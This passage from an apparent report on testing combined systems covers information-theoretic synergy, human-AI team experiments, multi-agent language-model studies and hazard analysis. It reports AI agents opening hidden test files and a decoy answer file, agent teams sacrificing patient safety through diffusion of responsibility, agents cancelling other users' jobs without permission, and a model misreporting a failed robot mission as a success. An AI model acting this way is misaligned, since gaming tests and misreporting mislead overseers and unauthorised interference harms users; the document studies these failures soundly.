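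With three or more sources, the problem may be more fundamental. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, discuss two independent bits plus a third that shows whether they differ. Together the three contain 2 bits of information, yet under widely accepted rules the decomposition has three pieces of 1 bit each. They attribute this mismatch to the standard list of pieces. They prove that two systems can match on every piece and still differ in total information, so a better definition of redundancy cannot solve the problem in general. The list also grows quickly, from 4 pieces for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four.

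Liardi and colleagues advise choosing a measure to suit the use. With small, noisy samples, for instance, it helps to use a measure whose value changes only slightly when the data change slightly. An engineer who wants to avoid the dispute over measures can report S − R, as long as it isn't presented as the synergy itself.

Informational synergy is also a poor guide to whether a system needs a part. Suppose two guards must both turn up to lift a barrier, and each turns up half the time. Knowing whether one guard turned up gives 0.31 bits about the outcome, and knowing about both gives 0.81, so S − R is only 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for the door and card reader. Someone who saw only the low score might conclude that the guards barely need each other, even though both are essential.

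### Causal emergence

In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced *causal emergence*, a theory that compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser description that merges several states into one. They set the system to each of its possible states equally often, let it take one step, and calculate the mutual information between the state they chose and the state that followed, which they call the *effective information*. The system shows causal emergence if the coarser description has more effective information than the detailed one.

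*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an example of an eight-state system whose best coarse description has 1 bit of effective information, 0.45 bits more than the detailed one. This happens, for instance, if seven of the states lead to one another at random and the eighth always leads to itself. Merging the seven removes the randomness, because the system always stays either in the group or in the eighth state. Similarly, "the operator has called the team" may have a more predictable effect than any exact pattern of voltages in the site's wiring.

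The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports Dewhurst's argument that the theory offers a kind of explanation but does not find new causal powers. Critics also object that there is no empirical reason to treat all states as equally likely, and that researchers rarely know both the detailed dynamics and the right way to merge states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the gain disappears if the states have their observed frequencies.

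*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) replies that, among the many measures and distributions tested, only Aaronson's case showed no causal emergence. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one formula, but this finding does not answer Dewhurst's objection.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, rebuilds the theory on two simpler quantities: how likely an effect is given its cause, and how unlikely it is without that cause. The new version assigns causal contributions to several levels of description instead of only the best one, and it discards coarse descriptions that do not match the system's behaviour, but it still gives every state equal weight in its calculations. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), other later work also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. Rosas and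 colleagues avoid merging states by defining causal emergence through partial information decomposition, but the dispute over redundancy in that method also applies to their definition.

Causal emergence could help the designer of a guarded site choose how much detail to put in a model. It does not measure how much better the sensors, operator and team perform together than apart.

### People and AI against the better of the two

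Researchers have compared people working with AI against people alone in hundreds of experiments, but far fewer also tested the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that did, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, yielding 370 comparisons. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

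| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved making decisions | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 |
| – where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

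One study in the collection used the same design for two tasks, and the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in only one of them. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

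Some arithmetic shows how good that judgment has to be. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases and a person on 70%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right on 56, only the AI on 24 and only the person on 14. In the 38 cases where only one is right, the person has to choose between the two answers. Always siding with the AI would give the right answer in 24 of these, or 63%, so the combination beats the AI only if the person chooses correctly more often than that. If the AI improves to 95%, the person has to choose correctly more than 89% of the time.

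*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives general conditions of this kind, which depend on whether either side can identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, the paper also found a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI made people less likely to correct it. Even when people trusted the AI too much, the combination could still do better than either side if the two made different errors.

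The 2024 average comes from studies of AI systems that are now old, most of them not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that even among those studies, the ones from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 papers and argued that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials and gave participants neither practice nor the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. Where people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the average effect was −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, but this came from only 24 comparisons and the uncertainty range included zero. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback,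 so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a version that updates itself and covers only generative AI. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. The pattern was much the same. The effect of combining people and AI was +0.53 compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Better models had therefore not removed the loss, at least in published experiments.

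The −0.35 figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten included the AI working alone. Most of the experiments can therefore show that AI helped people, but not whether adding people improved on the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is a correlation. The automation seems reasonably reliable, since a checking agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked.

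Neither analysis is evidence against emergent capabilities. The 2024 study required scores for the person alone and the AI alone, so, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, it left out tasks that one or both could not do without the other. A guarded site would not have qualified, because no part of it can intercept anyone by itself.

Many of the experiments in the 2024 collection also measured only accuracy, which can hide a gain in speed. The operator handled fewer real alarms correctly with the labelling software than without it, but the site stopped more intruders because the operator answered sooner.

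Results are better when people and AI judge separately and a rule combines their answers. Berger and colleagues say synergy is well documented in that setting. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because doctors and models made different kinds of errors. Larger groups also tend to be more accurate, so a fair test of mixing keeps the group the same size by replacing a doctor with a model.

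With separate judgments, the operator at the guarded site would check every alarm before seeing the software's label. This might catch intruders whom the software mistakes for animals, but the software would no longer save the operator time.

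## Testing teams of language-model agents

It is often easier to test what the combination adds in a team of AI agents than at the guarded site, because a single agent can usually attempt the whole task. A *language-model agent* is a large language model with tools, memory and a loop that lets it act over many steps. To fix a program, for example, it reads the files, changes one, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

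### How a team passes work along

In a typical team, one agent reads the task, divides it and writes instructions for the others. The others each work on their part with their own tools and report back in text, and the first agent assembles the results.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used a team like this, with one project manager and eight coders. Each agent has a queue of events, such as new tasks or messages. When an event arrives, software adds it to the model's input, and the model responds with text or commands for its tools. Agents can't see each other's reasoning, so they learn what another agent has found only if that agent sends a message or saves a file in a shared folder.

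The agents therefore write many of their own interfaces during the run. At the guarded site, an engineer can compare the tracker's data sheet with the drone's before anyone buys either. In a team of agents, the closest equivalent to a data sheet may be a sentence that the manager writes during the run, and it may write a different one in the next run, so checking the interfaces in one run is weak evidence about the next.

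### A rounding rule that no agent owned

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a small programming task. The study covers 1,902 runs with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some teams had to write a program that computes invoices in eight steps. The researchers' software assigned the steps, and each agent received full instructions for its own steps but little information about the rest.

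Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten, and every failure came from the handoff between step 7, which calculates the tax, and step 8, which formats the invoice. The instructions for step 7 were to pass the tax on unrounded, and those for step 8 were to round every figure once, at the end. In the smaller teams one agent had both instructions, but in the teams of eight they were split between two agents.

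Suppose an item costs $33.3333 after a discount, and tax is 10%. The total before rounding is about $36.6666, so the invoice should show $36.67. If the agent responsible for tax rounds the tax to $3.33, the total comes to $36.6633 and the invoice shows $36.66. The tests required exact answers, so this one-cent error would fail them.

The error in this example looks more like a correct result at each step. When the tax agent rounds, it makes a choice that another agent could question. The formatting agent receives only the number 3.33, which looks like any other amount of money, and adds it correctly. The finished program runs without an error message, so the agent that assembles it can truthfully report that it runs, but the output doesn't show that any agent made a choice about rounding.

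More discussion did not help. The agents discussed rounding in all ten failed runs and sent more messages than the teams of four. It would be better to give both steps to one agent, or to put the whole rule in both sets of instructions. Testing steps 7 and 8 together before testing the whole program would also expose the fault, as a trial with a runner exposes the mismatch between the tracker and the drone.

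Appointing a coordinator made no difference in this study. On a different task, teams of eight succeeded in 69 of 91 runs without a coordinator and 69 of 93 with one. The only change was a sentence in one agent's instructions calling it the coordinator, and the other agents did not start routing their messages through it.

Those 184 runs were part of a repeat experiment, which Destefanis and Aste ran because agents had opened the hidden tests in 234 of the original runs. In the repeat, they replaced the test file with a decoy, and agents opened it in 80% of runs, although nobody had told them to look for it. Testers have to keep the answers out of such a team's reach, or a pass may show only that the agents found them.

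### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to give single agents and teams the same tools and budget. They used six sets of tasks and nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent:* the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
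- *Centralised:* a lead agent divides the work and checks what comes back.
- *Decentralised:* the agents debate with one another and settle on an answer.
- *Hybrid:* a lead agent directs the others, who can also message one another.

The centralised design is closest to the typical team described above. Its results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
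|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third examines its operations, and none has to wait for the others. All four kinds of team beat the single agent on these tasks.

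In the planning tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. But looking up a recipe takes one command, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. The agents' messages to each other used up budget that they needed for reasoning, and all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

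Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the most robust result in the paper's statistical checks, but there were exceptions, such as office tasks, where decentralised teams scored 66.4%, slightly above the single agent's 62.9%. If the pattern holds, some tasks that now benefit from a team will stop benefiting as models improve, and the strongest models in the study are already more than a year old.

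It is unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But they also report that centralised teams achieved less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, at almost the same average success rate. Both can be true only if the matched budget excluded some tokens, such as those in messages. If teams used more tokens in total, the gain in finance is less impressive and the losses elsewhere are worse.

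The paper's claim that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times is based on an estimate of extra work from the agents' logs, not a count of wrong answers. Independent teams succeeded 37% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 18% more often.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict which design would do best. It chose correctly for 87% of the combinations they had held back, all from the same six sets of tasks. It predicted success rates much less reliably on a kind of task it had not been fitted to. For a new task, running the comparison again is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

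Larger teams also need more messages to coordinate. On a task where Destefanis and Aste gave each agent part of one specification, the average number of messages rose from 6 with two agents to 29 with four and 71 with eight. Much of the increase came from agents contacting one another for the first time, and it levelled off in the largest teams, which broadcast messages to everyone. Requiring teams of eight to share information through files cut their output tokens by about 42% on that task. On a task made up of sequential steps, the same requirement raised output tokens by 10%, because the agents were already passing their work through files.

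*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. But the total number of tokens kept rising with every agent added, and a buyer pays for the total, so this does not make eight the best team size. The buyer also needs to know whether the application works.

### Gains that disappear on a second run

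Some of these differences are only a few percentage points, and the same team can score differently on the same tasks from one day to the next. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested whether agents do better with a shared record of earlier failures, and in the process discovered how large this variation can be. In one set-up, software put a summary of the record in the agent's instructions. In another, it added a warning whenever the agent repeated an action from a failed attempt.

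They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks, with two attempts at each. On the first attempt the record was still empty, so neither set-up had anything to share and they should have done equally well. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then ran the whole experiment again:

| First attempts only | First experiment | Repeat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved only with the summary set-up | 27 | 18 | 45 |
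| Solved only with the warning set-up | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Same result with both | 64 | 61 | 125 |
| Gap in favour of the summary | +18 points | −3 points | +7.5 points |

In the first experiment, the summary set-up seemed 18 points better, and the gap was statistically significant even after correcting for three comparisons. The gap disappeared in the repeat. With the two experiments combined, the plausible range for the gap is −1 to +15 points, which includes zero.

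Some simple arithmetic shows how much variation to expect. Suppose two identical set-ups get different results on a share *d* of *n* tasks, and each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The standard deviation of the gap between them is

√(d / n)

If they differ on 32 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.32 / 100), or 5.7 points. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than 11 points in either direction about one time in 20.

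A gap of 18 points is well outside that range. It may have been a rare fluke, or something may have affected many tasks in the same session, such as a change in how the provider was running the model. Adding more tasks to the first session would have made a fluke less likely but would not have ruled out a problem with the session itself. Repeating the experiment at another time tests both explanations.

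Detecting a small gain takes far more tasks than most comparisons use. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculated the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, starting from a success rate of 50%:

| Real improvement | Tasks per set-up, different tasks for each | Tasks per set-up, same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

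Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten published gains from better coordination between agents. Seven were below 12 points, the top of the plausible range for the two set-ups in their experiment that were most alike on the first attempt. The seven gains may still be real, because they came from other models and tasks, and variation differs between tasks. In a smaller test on airline bookings, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found almost no variation. They call the comparison illustrative, but it shows that a gain of six points means little until someone has measured how much the same system varies on the same tasks.

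To settle such a question, the tester should first run one set-up against an identical copy of itself. The difference between the copies' results shows how much variation to expect, which the tester can use to choose the number of tasks. The two set-ups being compared should then attempt the same tasks in several separate sessions, in mixed order, so that a temporary problem with the provider's service affects both. A gain that appears in only one session is probably not worth paying for.

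Destefanis and Aste also found large differences between sessions. They collected one set of results twice, with identical instructions and the same model version. On the task with the divided specification, teams in one configuration sent an average of 31.4 messages in one collection and 2.0 in the other. Results for the chain of steps were much more stable, probably because it left the agents less freedom in how to organise themselves.

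Results from agents in the same run are not independent of each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about groups of eight interacting agents, where ten runs provide ten independent results, not 80.

By this standard, the largest effects in Kim and colleagues' comparison look reliable. Centralised teams gained 28 points in finance and lost 29 in planning, averaged over nine models. The decentralised teams' gain of less than four points on office tasks is much less certain. Individual results for software faults and command-line tasks are also much less certain, because they used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

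### Ten agents guess a number

A team's score does not show whether its members are coordinating. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game to measure coordination separately. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, all the agents receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". They cannot communicate and do not know the size of the group.

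Identical agents are bad at this game. Suppose the target is 500 and ten agents each guess 60. The sum is 600, which is too high, so they all drop to 40. The sum is now 400, which is too low, so they all go up again. The group does better if some agents hold their guesses steady while others adjust.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

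One of his measures compares the group as a whole with its members. Let V_t be the group's error in round t, and X_k,t the guess of agent k, relative to an equal share of the target. The score is

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

where I is mutual information and the sum covers all the agents. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their information is added up. That is a sign of synergy, although redundancy between the agents can hide it.

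After corrections for bias, the typical score was above zero with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling hundreds of groups, and a developer could not use the measure to determine whether a particular team is coordinating.

The prompts did change how the groups behaved. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased this consistency further. The guesses of any three agents carried information about the group's next error only when the prompt included that instruction.

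However, the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with a lot of both did better. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can change how agents coordinate, but weak evidence that the change is useful. It was also not designed to show that a group beats a single agent, which could find the number by repeatedly halving the range.

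*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) presents a more practical version of the problem. Nine agents choose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two, so a group can complete at most eight. If each agent independently picks the larger service with the probability that maximizes the group's average, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine always chose the same service, they would complete six jobs at the larger one or two at the smaller.

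In some of the study's groups, all nine agents received the same random number, while in others each agent received a different one. With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often under both conditions, but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. Copies of one model tend to respond to the same input in the same way, so a developer may have to make them differ on purpose. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal the wasted capacity, because each choice is reasonable by itself.

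### Diffusion of responsibility

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. As Srinivasan and colleagues summarise them, the types fall into three groups:

- *System design:* the task or the agents' roles are badly set up from the start.
- *Misalignment between agents:* they misunderstand one another, or work from different assumptions.
- *Verification:* nobody checks the result properly.

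Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report that the second group accounts for about 37% of failures in more than 1,600 logs. The invoice program could go in any of the three groups, because the division of work split the rule, the agents did not agree on it, and nobody tested the boundary. The groups are therefore more useful as a checklist than for finding a single cause.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied one failure in detail. They asked teams and single agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at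 least 27 to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents based on the same model. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on only one task, would not have predicted these results.

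Srinivasan and colleagues propose *diffusion of responsibility* as the explanation, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they were less likely to see that it missed patients. When they did see the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Each coder stayed within its own part, as instructed.

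Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap was only 4 points among runs that matched on whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This supports the explanation, but the behaviour was labelled by another language model that had access to each run's outcome, so the labels may be biased. Requiring the model to quote evidence from the logs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On the news task, the same analysis consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

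Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, reviews that focused on safety, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible. Two changes worked best together. The manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system, and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for checking the complete program and allowed to change any file. Programs from teams with both changes caught 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than those from ordinary teams.

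Part of that gain may come from caution rather than better teamwork, since a program that treats everybody catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, and concluded that the document made the agents more conservative. The safety lead did change those behaviours, so that result is better evidence that assigning responsibility helps.

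This result is consistent with Destefanis and Aste's finding that a coordinator made no difference, because their coordinator had only a title. The ordinary teams in the sepsis study already had a manager, and the safety lead added a specific job that nobody else had, with the power to do it. Similarly, at the guarded site, somebody needs the job of following the intruder after the first radio call, and giving one guard the title "team leader" would not be enough.

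All the agents in the study used one company's models and shared a goal. The next section covers the different problem of models that are safe separately but unsafe in combination.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents increasingly share resources with agents that serve someone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. In three of its settings, the users shared a computing budget, a software release queue, or a fully booked clinic's calendar. The scores for the first two are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic's score is the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they displaced.

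| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

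With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Adding a lead that had no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

The effect of letting agents send messages depended on the setting. Opus 5 teams sharing the computing budget achieved 30% of the best value when they could send messages and 7% when they could not. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded about 70% of the time with messages and 81% without them. The clinic agents without messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which may have been enough. Testing in only one of these settings could therefore mislead a developer about whether to keep the message channel.

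Lack of information was often not the main problem at the clinic. In one version, the facts about each patient's urgency arrived in several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents had often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

New instructions fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator does not seem to have had the new instructions, so the result shows that clear rules can improve a team's performance but does not show that a team is better than a coordinator with the same rules.

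A group score can also hide harm to individual users. Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. The GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so choosing a team by its total score would favour agents that cancel other people's work. The required outcome should therefore include a limit on unauthorised changes, as the guarded site has a limit on wasted call-outs.

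### A language model that directs robots

Most of these experiments took place entirely in software, where an agent can retry a failed step cheaply. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, tested a language model that directs real robots in a busy office park. The robots differed in what they could do:

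- *Jackal:* a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner.
- *Husky:* a larger wheeled robot that can cross rough ground, but has only a laser scanner and so has trouble recognising objects.
- *Spot:* a four-legged robot with a camera and the best mobility of the ground robots.
- *Drone:* a fast aircraft that maps the area from 30 metres up.

A user describes the mission in ordinary language, such as dealing with a chemical spill. The language model, GPT-4.1, splits the mission into smaller tasks and works out which must come first. Separate software assigns each task to a suitable robot, preferring nearby ones. The robots report what they find, and the model revises the plan. In one mission, two robots, a Husky and a Spot, searched at the same time, and a third, a Jackal, delivered a containment package after they had located the chemical container.

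The system also uses a form of interface contract, in which each action has conditions that must hold before a robot can start it. For example, a robot can inspect only an object that is visible and reachable on the current map. If the model tells a robot to inspect something unreachable, software rejects the order and returns the reason as text, and the model tries again. These contracts are fixed before the mission, even though the model writes the plan during it.

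The system completed 14 of 16 real missions, or 87.5%. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 62% to 98%. In 24 simulated missions, it succeeded about 92% of the time on average, compared with 42% for an earlier language-model planner.

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested the system on six missions with different parts removed. Without reports from the robots, it completed none of them, which is strong evidence that the reports are necessary. Without the step where the language model reasons about its plan, it completed five, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the software that assigns tasks, it completed all six but chose the best robot less often, because the language model did not take distance into account. They did not compare the team with a single robot, although some missions needed abilities that no one robot had.

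The robots' reports can leave out information that another robot needs. Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) note in *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* that robot teams usually share maps and assignments, but not when a robot made an observation or why it changed its plan. If one robot reports that a corridor is blocked, the next robot also needs to know whether that observation is a minute or a day old.

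A language model can misread a correct report. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' experiments, a robot failed to complete its task and the system reported the failure, but the language model misinterpreted the report and reported the mission as a success. The contracts could not catch this error because they check whether an order is possible, not whether the mission is finished. An operator who relied on the model's summary would have recorded a success, so when testing such a team, someone should check in person whether the package arrived.

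## Searching for capabilities and failures nobody specified

Every test described so far checks a system against a statement of what it should do. The owner of the guarded site wants the guards to stop four in five intruders and waste no more than two call-outs a night. Neither requirement covers how the guards treat an electrician who comes at 3 a.m. to fix a light, so the site would still pass if they forced an electrician to the ground once a week.

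Nobody can write a test for a problem they haven't thought of, but the owner can search for such problems by going through the links between the parts and asking how each could cause harm. The owner can also study the strangest runs of a simulation or pay people to attack the site in any way they like.

### Four questions about every link

Accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks.

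The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such accidents in advance. The analyst works through four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part, including the commands and the information that comes back.
3. Ask how each command could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out what could cause that to happen.

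The third stage uses four questions. Here they are for an aircraft's automatic brakes, which is the handbook's example, and for the call that sends the guarded site's team to an intruder:

| How the command could be unsafe | Automatic brakes | Operator's call to the team |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent | The brakes stay off after landing | The operator takes a crawling intruder for a fox |
| It causes harm when given | The brakes come on during take-off | The guards go after the electrician, or to the wrong side of the site |
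| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The brakes come on too long after touchdown | The call comes before the operator knows the location, or after the intruder reaches the building |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the aircraft slows to taxiing speed | The operator stops reporting the intruder's position, or keeps the team searching after a false alarm |

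An intruder could exploit the last of these problems by throwing a stone at the far fence, waiting for the guards to run there, and then climbing. If this adds two minutes to the team's response, the probability of interruption falls from 0.61 to 0.26. An intruder who arrived at random would rarely benefit, because two wasted call-outs, each with a ten-minute search, take up only 20 minutes of a twelve-hour night, or about 3%. The owner could limit the effect of such a decoy by keeping one guard at the hut, or by having the operator call off searches sooner.

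STPA considers the worst case partly because an average would hide this problem. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe command even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail too. They also insist that each entry include the context that makes the command unsafe, as in "the operator calls the team to the far fence while someone is climbing by the gate." The drawback is a long list with no indication of which entries are likely.

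Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits into one of them. An analyst can still overlook a context, such as a rental car on a ferry. They also say that in every comparison STPA found everything older methods found, plus many more scenarios, at a much lower cost. They teach the method, so their assessment deserves some caution. One clear strength of STPA is its treatment of timing, which two of the four categories cover. Larwood and colleagues' method for analysing handovers between people and machines left timing to be added later.

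*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems. It recommends starting early enough to influence the design, but notes that the analysis can also help with systems already in use.

### Extreme runs and attacks on the whole site

A simulation can produce combinations of events that no analyst would think to list. Arnold and colleagues, for example, discovered fires spreading over whole districts of their simulated city when they looked at plots of the results. The guarded site's owner could sort simulated nights by quantities missing from the specification, such as how long the hut stood empty, and read the logs of the most extreme nights.

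Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If something happens in one run in 1,000, a set of 265 runs has a 23% chance of including it, while 3,000 runs have a 95% chance. Software can often find trouble faster by repeatedly changing the simulated intruder's moves and keeping the changes that make the result worse. An extreme result may come from a programming error, so the owner should try to reproduce it at the real site.

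Human testers can find things that the simulation leaves out, especially if they have a goal and can choose their own methods. A tester who has to get past a sensor will probably try crawling, but one who only has to reach the building might throw 30 stones an hour at the fence. Each sensor would correctly report a disturbance and the operator would correctly dismiss it, so tests of the individual parts would find nothing wrong. But false alarms at the site would rise from 60 to 90 an hour, and the longer queue at the operator's screen would reduce the probability of interruption to 0.44.

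### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that combines radar, computers, missile launchers and a crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nine missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending. Crews fired at all nine, succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

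The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors:

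| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Rules of engagement | They did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little focus on false alarms |
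| Operating alone | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US |
| Battery's identification equipment | It lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used |
| Aircraft's identification equipment | It had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the crew did not know about |
| Airspace planning | The route back to base did not take account of the Patriot batteries' positions |
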